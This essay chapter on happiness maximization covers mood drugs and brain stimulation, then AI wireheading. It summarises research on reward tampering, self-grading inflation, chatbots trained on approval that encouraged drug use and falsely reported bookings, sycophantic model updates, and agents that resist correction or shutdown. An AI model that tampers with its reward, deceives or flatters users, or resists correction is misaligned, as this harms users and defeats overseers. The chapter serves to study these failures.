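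*Antidepressants for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals* (Repantis, Schlattmann and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 135 articles, published up to July 2007, on experiments that gave healthy people either a placebo or one of eleven modern antidepressants. Most of the trials tested a single dose, although antidepressants usually take weeks to help patients. Only 17 studies lasted longer than two weeks, and one lasted six weeks, the usual length of a trial in depressed patients. Hardly any of the researchers set out to learn whether the drugs made people happier. They mostly studied side effects or whether people could drive safely after a dose.

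A single dose had no effect on mood and made people slightly drowsy. For repeated doses, the reviewers could combine mood results from 14 studies, which lasted 17 days on average. They found no significant effect at the first two assessments, but at the third and last, people on the drug scored 0.51 standard deviations higher than those on placebo. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person on the drug would be at about the 70th percentile of the placebo group.

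An effect of that size would matter if it were real and lasted, but there are reasons to doubt it. Many trials gave no usable figures, often because they had found no effect, and the reviewers warn that including them might have shrunk the estimate. In one trial, twelve people who took fluoxetine (Prozac) for a week became more discontented than they were on placebo. In another, eleven volunteers living in a residential laboratory rated themselves less content and less sociable on the drug.

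Repantis and colleagues say in their discussion that antidepressants seem able to raise the mood of healthy people, but in their conclusions that they found no consistent evidence of enhancement. Walker quotes the first remark and calls the evidence tantalizing, though he admits that nobody knows whether the drugs would work as happiness pills. *Do Antidepressants Cure or Create Abnormal Brain States?*, a critical essay from 2006, says that antidepressants don't appear to lift healthy people's mood. With so few long trials, it is better to conclude that there is no consistent evidence of enhancement, which leaves open what would happen over five or ten years.

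A later experiment suggests why any benefit might be slow to appear. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* reports a placebo-controlled study of 64 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 38. SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac, made people's processing of rewards more positive. The researchers think this bias may change mood only after a delay. If so, the drugs would improve mood by changing how people respond to good events, and might do little for someone who experienced none.

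Side effects in the healthy volunteers were common but usually mild, mostly nausea, headaches and poor sleep. Walker mentions a more worrying informal study by the psychiatrist David Healy, in which antidepressants seemed to improve some healthy volunteers' mood but also to cause suicidal thoughts. Walker knew of no study that had confirmed the finding.

Another side effect matters for Pearce's hope of raising people's baseline mood while leaving their responses to events intact. *Apathy associated with antidepressant drugs*, a review of 50 articles, concludes that antidepressants, usually SSRIs, can cause apathy or emotional blunting. Patients then react less to events that would once have moved them strongly, and their baseline mood may not have risen at all. A patient whose strong feelings were mostly painful might welcome this, but a healthy person with more joy than grief would probably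 be worse off.

### The patient who wanted to be a little happier

Electrodes act faster than tablets, and doctors can adjust their effect by changing the voltage. In *deep brain stimulation*, implanted electrodes deliver a continuous current from a battery under the skin. Surgeons now use it mainly for illnesses such as Parkinson's disease. A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. Frank describes the man's visit to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each one.

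| Voltage | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At four volts, the man smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At five, he felt almost uncontrollable ecstasy. They settled on three volts, which left his happiness and anxiety at roughly normal levels. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the current up so that he could be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The man accepted this but eventually stopped coming for check-ups.

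Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 paper, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", and argued that doctors need not exceed a therapeutic setting just because a patient asks them to, since patients don't choose the settings of their pacemakers either. Frank objects that few patients understand heart rhythms, whereas everybody is an expert on their own mood. His point is fair about how the man felt at four volts, but weaker about how he would have felt after a year at that setting, which neither he nor his doctors knew.

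The case is the best evidence here that an electrode can produce real happiness as well as wanting, since the man said how he felt while the current was on. But he rated only a few minutes of one session, and one volt separated the top score from a state that frightened him. Synofzik's refusal was sensible, but it meant that nobody found out whether the happiness would last. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a similar patient, who felt very happy with her stimulation although it had not helped her obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her psychiatrist stopped the treatment. Long-term evidence is lacking partly because doctors treat unusual happiness as a sign that the stimulator is set wrong.

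Patients with severe depression sometimes improve for longer. In 2003 Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on a former nurse whom no treatment had helped. When they switched on one electrode contact, she felt a sudden calm that she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when they switched it off. This first study had six patients, and those who felt such a lift had a good chance of getting better over the following months. Mayberg says that the lasting improvement was gradual and had nothing to do with euphoria. She says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them.

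The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer stimulates his patients' medial forebrain bundle, a tract that rats will press a lever to stimulate until they collapse. He told Frank that his patients had never become manic. When he set the current too high, the worst they felt was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. His experience suggests that patients at clinical settings don't respond as the rats do, but not that the treatment would make a contented person happier.

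Layard and De Neve's account of adaptation is one reason to think that relief from misery might last longer than bliss. They say people get used to most hardships and most good fortune, but hardly at all to mental pain or chronic physical pain. Someone freed from depression therefore keeps much of the gain, while someone who was already content and becomes happier may slip back. If this is right, a government seeking the most happiness per pound should spend first on treating misery, as Layard and De Neve recommend.

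Cost alone would not rule out electrodes for healthy people. Frank puts the price of a system at about $20,000 and of the operation at $50,000 to $100,000, with a $5,000 battery that needs replacing every three to five years. With four replacements, twenty years of stimulation would cost between $90,000 and $140,000, not counting check-ups or the surgery to change batteries. If it raised a person's life satisfaction by one point throughout, it would produce 20 WELLBYs at $4,500 to $7,000 each, well below the £13,000 at which British officials value one. The operation would then pass a cost-benefit test, although cheaper ways of helping people might be better value. But there is no evidence that a healthy person would stay a point happier for twenty years, or that the gain would justify the risks of brain surgery.

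### Lithium and suicide

Naturally occurring lithium in drinking water reaches far more people than any electrode. Researchers in several countries have mostly found somewhat fewer suicides in regions where the water contains more lithium. These comparisons can mislead, because the regions may also differ in wealth, religion or access to doctors. Danish researchers who followed individual residents found no clear protective effect.

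The doses of lithium in drinking water are also very small. A person who drinks two litres a day of water with 50 micrograms of lithium per litre gets a tenth of a milligram. A common daily prescription for bipolar disorder contains well over a hundred milligrams, more than a thousand times as much. A tiny dose over a lifetime might still have an effect, but we can't infer that from the effects of the prescribed dose.

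Even a proven effect on suicide would show little about contentment. In a country with ten suicides a year for every 100,000 people, a 10% fall would save one life per 100,000 people each year. That would be valuable, but it could happen without any change in everyone else's mood. Lithium, for example, might prevent suicides by making people less impulsive without making them happier.

### A drug that worked

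On this evidence, a government could not keep its citizens content with existing drugs or brain stimulation. It could relieve some people's misery and make others briefly euphoric. Happiness maximization would therefore not oblige officials to hand out soma in the near future.

However, the obstacle seems technical and may not last. Berridge and Kringelbach note that most people rate their current mood at 6 or 7 on a ten-point scale on which 5 is neutral, while a lucky few may live at around 8. Friedman's cheerful widow had been happy all her life. Whatever feedback keeps moods from drifting upwards evidently lets some brains settle at a higher level than others. Nobody knows how to move a brain to the higher level, but some people live there without growing tolerant to it.

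Suppose researchers give a new tablet to ten thousand healthy people for ten years. Their life satisfaction rises by a point and stays there, they suffer no side effects, and those who stop taking it feel no worse than before. Someone who opposed soma only because it wouldn't work should welcome this result and want the government to buy the tablet. Layard and De Neve could consistently accept that conclusion. A critic alarmed by the result must have had a main objection other than tolerance or side effects, and would need to explain what is wrong with a tablet that works as promised.

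The record of real drugs gives the maximizer another argument against step (4). Almost everyone has seen what alcohol or heroin can do to people, and may imagine similar harm when they think of soma, even after being told that it is harmless. Their revulsion may be a sound response to the drugs they know, carried over to a very different one. Silverstein thinks people similarly carry over their dislike of deception to a machine where deception never hurts them. This makes readers' disgust at soma weaker evidence that a safe drug would be wrong. It does much less to explain away their disgust at the Epsilons, whose contentment comes mostly from how they were grown in bottles and conditioned in the nursery.

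## Why a machine told to maximize happiness might alter people or its own measure

An AI system told to maximize happiness would feel no disgust at soma or the Epsilons. It could also pursue happiness more single-mindedly than the World State, which teaches babies to hate roses because a love of nature doesn't keep factories busy. If it were better than human scientists at finding out why some people stay cheerful all their lives, it might supply the lasting happiness that today's drugs and electrodes do not. Writers on AI have worried about such a machine for about twenty-five years, often calling the problem wireheading. They use the word both for a machine that alters people to make them happy and for one that alters its own measure of happiness, which makes nobody happier.

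### From the rat's lever to the falsified survey

The word "wireheading" goes back to Olds and Milner's rats, which pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, sees a precise analogy in *reinforcement learning*, a way of building AI systems in which a program tries actions and aims to maximize a number it receives, called the reward. A program that raises this number directly does what the rats did. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, similarly define wireheading in AI as manipulating how reward is measured instead of pursuing the objective the reward is meant to encourage.

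A rat with an electrode in its brain can stimulate only itself, but a machine rewarded for making people happy could intervene in two places. It could tamper with the measure, for instance by overwriting survey answers, which would raise its score without making anyone feel better. It could also put electrodes into people to make them feel happy, which would be engineered contentment produced by a machine instead of by the World Controllers of Brave New World.

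If happiness is the standard, a machine that tampers with its own measure has failed, and a hedonist has as much reason to fear this as anyone else. But engineered contentment succeeds by that standard, so anyone who calls it a malfunction must think the designers wanted, or should have wanted, something more than happiness, which is what the Brave New World objection is meant to show.

Suppose a government tells a machine to make people happier in a country where they average 6 out of 10, both in surveys and in how they feel from hour to hour. The machine can do one of three things, with these invented results:

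| Action | Reported happiness | Felt happiness | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve lives | 7.5 | 7.5 | £20 billion |
| Falsify reports | 10 | 6 | £10 million |
| Alter brains | 9.5 | 9.5 | £5 billion |

What it does depends on the objective:

| Objective | Action selected |
|---|---|
| Highest reported happiness | Falsify reports |
| Most reported happiness gained per pound | Falsify reports |
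| Highest felt happiness | Alter brains |
| Most felt happiness gained per pound | Alter brains |

Altering brains costs less than improving lives and produces more happiness on both measures, so no objective that counts only happiness and cost could favour improving lives, however it weighted the two. This depends on altering brains working as well as the table supposes. With present-day drugs and electrodes, it might raise felt happiness no higher than 6, and a machine that maximized felt happiness would instead mend people's houses and treat their illnesses. The machine would look benevolent until a better technique became available, when it would switch to altering brains.

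### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed almost exactly this kind of machine. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because they are ambiguous and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Instead of rules, he wanted to give machines unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as the source of their reward. These machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat the predictions as rewards.

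Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. If nine people rate their lives at 7 and one at 2, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 7 when the unhappy one dies. Layard and De Neve avoid this problem by using the sum of happiness, which would fall from 65 to 63. Hibbard's model for the machine was a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to the one who needs it.

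Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's happiness-maximizing machine would end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard answered that this assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* replies that telling two things apart is different from putting them in different categories. Suppose the training examples include smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats. A concept that covers only human smiles fits all of these examples, but so does one that also covers molecular smiley faces, because the examples include none. A machine with the broader concept could see the difference clearly and still count both as smiles, much as people say the Mona Lisa is smiling although she is only paint.

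Hibbard was right to expect machines to become very good at recognizing faces. But an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Yudkowsky also raised an objection that applies even if the machine learns exactly what a human smile is. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles.

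Nobody in either of Yudkowsky's examples is any happier, so both are cases of tampering with the measure. A hedonist could accept them and ask for a better happiness detector. By the time of the dispute, Hibbard had moved beyond hard-wired recognition of expressions, and his later proposal was for machines to value people's long-term life satisfaction. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He added that the argument about smiley faces was now moot. Much of the dispute had concerned machines that mismeasure happiness, but the error Hibbard admitted would remain in a machine that measured it correctly.

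In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for a machine meeting the letter of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into beaming grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom adds that the machine may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

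The grins are perverse on anyone's view, since nobody values a smile just for the position of the facial muscles. Whether the electrodes are perverse depends on what the programmers intended. If the programmers were hedonists who cared only about total happiness, the electrodes achieve what they intended.

### When tampering pays

Africa and Ting prove a short result about when tampering is the best policy. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 at each step, and let a reward one step later count for γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is less than 1. Suppose tampering always earns 1 and is always available, while honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Tampering for ever is then worth

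1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

Working honestly for one step and tampering from then on is worth at most r + γ / (1 − γ), which is 1 − r less than tampering from the start. With γ at 0.9 and r at 0.75, tampering from the start is worth 10, and working honestly for one step first is worth at most 9.75. Since even one honest step reduces the total reward, an agent that maximizes its reward will never take one.

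The argument that the machine would tamper rests on strong assumptions. If engineers check the surveys and switch off any machine whose scores look too good, the machine may lose more than it gains by tampering. It then has a reason to behave honestly, but only while the engineers can catch it.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the same temptation with an imagined device, the *delusion box*. It is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify the information it receives from its surroundings. They ask which of four ideal agents would use one:

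- A reinforcement-learning agent would set its reward to the maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent would feed itself observations that show the goal achieved.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by correctly guessing what it will observe next, would feed itself something easy to guess.
- A knowledge-seeking agent would mostly leave the box alone, because it can learn nothing about the world from data it made up.

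The reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. The threshold is a probability of at most 1 / (2 − r), where r is the reward the agent expects without the box, as a fraction of the maximum. This bound is about 67% for an agent that expects half the maximum and about 91% for one that expects nine tenths, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain. The knowledge-seeking agent never uses the box, but it offers little help to a government that wants its citizens to be happy, since it seeks only knowledge.

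Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent needs to falsify only its reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else. They then consider agents whose surroundings can rewrite their code, which makes the agents in a sense mortal. With a delusion box, an ideal reinforcement-learning agent of this sort can behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and it only has to stay as it is. A machine that falsified happiness surveys might therefore be worse than useless, because it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or correct the figures.

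### Two places to corrupt a score

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into two kinds. A reward function, usually a computer program, takes in information about the world and puts out a reward. *Reward function tampering* means inappropriately influencing the function itself, for example by rewriting it to award 10 whatever happens. *RF-input tampering* means inappropriately influencing the information the function receives, as when a machine forges survey answers but leaves the scoring formula alone.

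They look for *instrumental goals*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. To find such goals, they draw *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what affects what. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Even when there is such a path, the agent may not have the goal.

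A diagram for the happiness machine would have at least four paths:

- action → living conditions → felt happiness → survey answers → reward
- action → brains → felt happiness → survey answers → reward
- action → survey answers → reward
- action → scoring formula → reward

The machine could change the scoring formula, which is reward function tampering, or alter the survey answers directly, which is RF-input tampering. Altering people's brains is neither, because it changes how people feel and their answers then accurately reflect those feelings. An engineer who prevented both kinds of tampering would still leave the machine able to alter brains.

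The distinction between altering people and altering the measure is less clear for life satisfaction. A woman who rates her life is the measuring instrument, and her rating depends on her standards as well as her circumstances. If the machine lowers her standards until she gives her life a 10, it has altered both her and the measure. Sleep-teaching works partly this way.

Everitt and colleagues also apply their distinction to people. They treat pleasure-producing drugs and electrodes as resembling reward function tampering, because these raise the reward directly, and virtual reality as a form of RF-input tampering, because it gives the brain false information about what is going on. Soma fits the first category and Nozick's machine the second. An electrode in a person's brain corrupts her reward system if that system is supposed to track her life, but a machine whose task is to make her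 feel good can complete that task by implanting one.

### Judging the future by today's standard

A standard agent judges each future moment by the reward function that will be in force at that moment. That is why rewriting the function looks attractive. The remedy that Everitt and colleagues call *current-RF optimization*, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to judge every future moment by the function in force now. If Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, Θₜ the reward function at that time and Θₖ the reward function at the present time k, the agent stops maximizing the first of these sums and maximizes the second:

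Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Suppose the happiness machine could rewrite its scoring function to award 10 for everything. If it scores the resulting future by the rewritten function, it predicts a 10 every time. If it scores that future by its present function, which measures how people feel, the rewrite gains it nothing because people will still be at 6.

Hibbard gives a human parallel in his 2013 note. He says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife now and can foresee that addiction would make him stop valuing them. He doesn't factor in how good the drug would feel to his future self.

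Everitt and colleagues show a problem with this remedy in a small simulated world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially favours rocks by mistake. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on two tiles. A standard agent uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and collects both.

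An agent with the remedy behaves differently depending on how it plans. If it takes into account that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user, because a future without rocks is bad by its present standard. If it plans as though its present function will guide it throughout, it has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. A happiness machine that plans the first way would resist engineers who wanted to give it a better aim after reading Huxley.

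For the latter sort of agent, Everitt and colleagues conclude that influencing the reward function is not an instrumental goal, however capable the agent is. They assume that the function rewards states of the world rather than its own future contents, and that it is private, meaning it affects the world only through what the agent does. If people could read the function and treated the machine better when they liked what they saw, the function would not be private, and the machine could gain by changing it.

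A machine that judges outcomes by its current reward function can still falsify that function's inputs. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues recommend rewarding the agent according to its beliefs. In another version of the simulated world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. An agent that has done this knows the diamonds aren't real, so a reward based on an accurate reading of its beliefs would be zero. Reading those beliefs accurately may be hard, but it is at least a different problem from protecting the camera.

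### What a secure measure leaves open

Suppose these repairs work, so that the machine can't gain by rewriting its function or forging its evidence, and its function rewards felt happiness. In the three-action table, falsifying the reports now scores 6, improving lives 7.5 and altering brains 9.5. The machine therefore alters people's brains, which it might not have done before the repairs, when it could still gain by cheating.

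Everitt and colleagues say that their methods do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. The Brave New World objection raises that problem for a reward function based on felt happiness.

Forbidding the machine to act on brains may not solve the problem, because each prohibition leaves the next-best method open, as Bostrom's example of a machine told to make people smile suggests. The scope of the ban is also hard to define. It would have to allow an antidepressant for a woman whose illness distorts her view of her life, but rule out soma for tenants with damp walls. Conversation changes brains too, and a sufficiently persuasive machine could condition people a good deal just by talking to them.

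A better idea is to give the machine the task of finding out what people value and promoting that. People value more than happiness, as Yudkowsky says of himself, and the machine would then have to take account of it. Everitt and colleagues describe one version, *direct learning*. The machine treats the right reward function as an unknown fact and what people say and do as evidence about it. Since it can't change the fact, it has no reason to forge the evidence, which would only mislead it. Under assumptions like the earlier ones, the only thing it wants from the evidence is more information. (This isn't wholly reassuring, because it might interrogate people by force.)

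Such a machine could treat people differently according to what they care about. About half of the respondents in Hindriks and Douven's survey accepted a daily pill for near-constant pleasure, and about half refused. The machine might offer the pill to the first group and look for other ways to help the second, much as Haybron and Tiberius think officials should. But direct learning treats people's values as fixed, and the machine may be able to change them.

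### Bob and the conspiracies

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this difficulty with a hypothetical man called Bob. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob hates the idea of being shown them and scores it at −100. If the system shows him them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each later showing at +100.

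It seems natural to judge each moment by the standards the person holds at the time. If leaving Bob alone counts as 0, the first round of conspiracies scores −100 and each later round scores +100, so two rounds total 0 and three total +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a person's average reward after a permanent change would be higher than the best average available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change, because the initial loss becomes negligible. Layard and De Neve's formula led to a similar conclusion about conditioning children not to miss freedom.

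Making a system plan less far ahead does not reliably stop it from influencing people, because some kinds of influence work immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets attention today but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it even when a far-sighted one might not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and find that every one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Five of them show the range:

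| Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | The system converts him | Later approval outweighs his objection |
| Bob as he ends up | The system converts him | Nothing he thought earlier counts |
| Bob as he starts out | The system leaves him alone | A Bob who started as a conspiracy theorist could never leave |
| Bob as he would be without the system | The system leaves him alone | The system can't help him grow beyond that |
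| Every Bob he might become | The system leaves him alone | It may never be allowed to do anything |

A system that judges outcomes by a person's starting values can also make him miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a young man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. The system encourages him, he becomes one, and he hates it. The system keeps him at it because the young Derek would have wanted it to.

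The desire machine raised the same problem. Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics can't settle whether the influence is desirable, because the same numbers used for Bob can fit a different story in which it looks desirable. A boy who hates practising the piano may be glad of his lessons at twenty, and his scores could be the same as Bob's, so a machine given only the scores could not distinguish education from conditioning.

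Requiring every possible self to agree is the safest of these rules. It would certainly have prevented the World State, but it might also have prevented schools. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That is a fair point, but people who help a friend can seldom remake her values quickly, so the question of how far to go is rarely urgent.

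### Whether reward becomes the goal

All these arguments assume that the machine chooses its actions by how much reward they will bring. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In training, he argues, reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought produced it, but the system need not end up caring about reward, or even representing it. A system rewarded for comforting people may simply come to comfort people, and have no interest in seizing control of the reward signal even if it understands that doing so would bring enormous reward.

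Evolution is a parallel case. The writer Brian Tomasik describes humans as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people want food, company and the happiness of those they love, and many use contraception. Silverstein's account of how people come to want truth and friendship for their own sake is similar. If reward shapes AI systems in the same way, one trained on human happiness might be as unwilling to put people in tanks as most people are to enter them.

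Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that every trained system will wirehead. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because a system that doesn't pursue reward may not pursue people's happiness either. If it learned to make people smile or say they are happy, it might pursue that instead. The argument also has little bearing on a machine that engineers deliberately build to compare actions and carry out the one with the highest predicted happiness. That machine would go through the three-action table exactly as described.

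What the system does during training also matters. If it happens to find a way to falsify its score, reward will strengthen that habit like any other. Similarly, a rat that has never touched the lever does not crave it, but Olds's rats learned to press it within minutes.

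## What AI systems trained on rewards and human approval have done

Researchers have tested on a small scale whether an AI system that can reach such a lever learns to press it. These systems learned from grades, from an artificial signal of satisfaction or from people's approval. Nobody told them to maximize human happiness, so each case bears on only one part of what a happiness machine might do.

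### Models that graded their own work

In an experiment that followed their proof about tampering, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They trained each model in three ways. In the first, an outside check of the answer set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside check still set the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third used the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

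Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average true score. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't, so more than half of it was ordinary overconfidence and the reward added about 0.37. Llama's reward for summaries climbed to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with the 0.20 it reached with an outside check. These true scores came from counting words shared with a reference summary. Because this method gives even a good summary a lower score if its wording differs, it may account for some of the overconfidence.

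Grade inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clear. This matters for the happiness machine because a person's wellbeing is much harder to check than the verdict of a film review. But tampering didn't always replace the work, as Mistral still got about three quarters of its sums right while inflating its grades.

This is the simplest form of the falsified survey, in which the machine fills in the answers itself. The models didn't need to have reward as a goal for this to happen, as Turner's account would predict. But the models were small, and a sensible government would not let a machine write its own survey results.

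### A satisfaction signal with a reset button

One might hope to make tampering unattractive by limiting how much satisfaction a machine can collect. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a program that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The program had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew until the program relieved it. The total drive D was the sum of the squared needs, so it began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the program earned satisfaction whenever D fell. Over an episode of T steps, all the terms cancel except the first and last:

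(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

A program can get at most 0.75 from satisfaction alone, and up to 1 more for reaching the goal. Metoyer then gave some programs an extra action that set all three needs to zero. The best plans Metoyer found used this action once or twice and then went to the goal, scoring at least 1.46 on every layout checked.

The programs nevertheless failed to learn the task. With the reset action, 2 of 80 training runs succeeded, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world the figures were 0 and 20 out of 20. When Metoyer replayed the failed programs, they were collecting 93% to 96% of the available satisfaction and almost nothing else. One setting shows how the signal went from help to hindrance:

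| What the program learned from | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal | 11 of 20 |
| The same, plus satisfaction | 20 of 20 |
| The same, plus a free reset | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with each reset costing 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with each reset costing 0.1 | 20 of 20 |

Satisfaction was a useful guide as long as it depended on what the program did in the world. The comparison with the tenants on soma, who stop ringing the council about the damp, is weak because the programs had hardly chosen contentment over work. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in half of the settings they pressed the reset less often than they would have by chance. Metoyer makes no claim about evolved drives and blames the learning method, since a better learner would discover that reaching the goal brings more reward.

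This result is therefore nearly the opposite of the self-grading experiment, where tampering was the best policy and a better learner would tamper more. A cap on satisfaction does not protect a weak learner, but the result gives little reason to expect the same failure from a very capable one. The results with penalties for pressing are more encouraging. Metoyer had predicted that programs would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and never learn the task, but every run learned it.

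### Training for a thumbs-up

A chatbot can influence whether users approve of its answers, though it can't reset their needs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, to get good ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another set, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the system, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

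Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so and the rest giving sensible ratings. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else proper advice. This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

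The remedies they tried often worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Bostrom's smile-making machine gets around prohibitions in the same way.

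When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always cited the user's wellbeing to justify the harmful advice. An official would therefore learn very little from reading such reasoning to check whether a machine cared about happiness.

These users were simulations, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to be easy to exploit. A happiness maximizer can also condemn everything the chatbot did. A man who relapses because a chatbot therapist told him to go ahead may give it a thumbs-up that evening, but he will probably be less happy by the end of the month. The experiment is therefore evidence that approval is a poor measure of happiness, but not that a machine with a good measure would start altering people's brains.

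### The GPT-4o update

Six months later, something similar happened with real users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for this tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice.

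The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. So the ratings were probably only part of the cause. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it.

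In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help with a man who regrets his impulsive decision within a week, but not with Bob, who stays satisfied once a system has converted him to conspiracy theories. Hibbard's later proposal has the same weakness.

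Models have continued to flatter users since the bad update. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. In one example, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. A conversation counted as a failure if the model gave in, praised too much or obscured its real conclusion. Failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. About a third of the failures were severe, and nearly all came after the first reply. The scenarios were meant to provoke flattery, so these figures don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

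Pulipaka and colleagues also found that developers could reduce flattery by instructing models to put accuracy first. This cut Gemini's failures from 64% to 7% and Astra's from 27% to 3%. But it also made Gemini colder, and in a separate set of conversations Gemini failed to respond properly to users' feelings or choices 42% of the time, up from 5%. When the instruction asked for both accuracy and warmth, Gemini's flattery rate was 25% and it was almost never cold.

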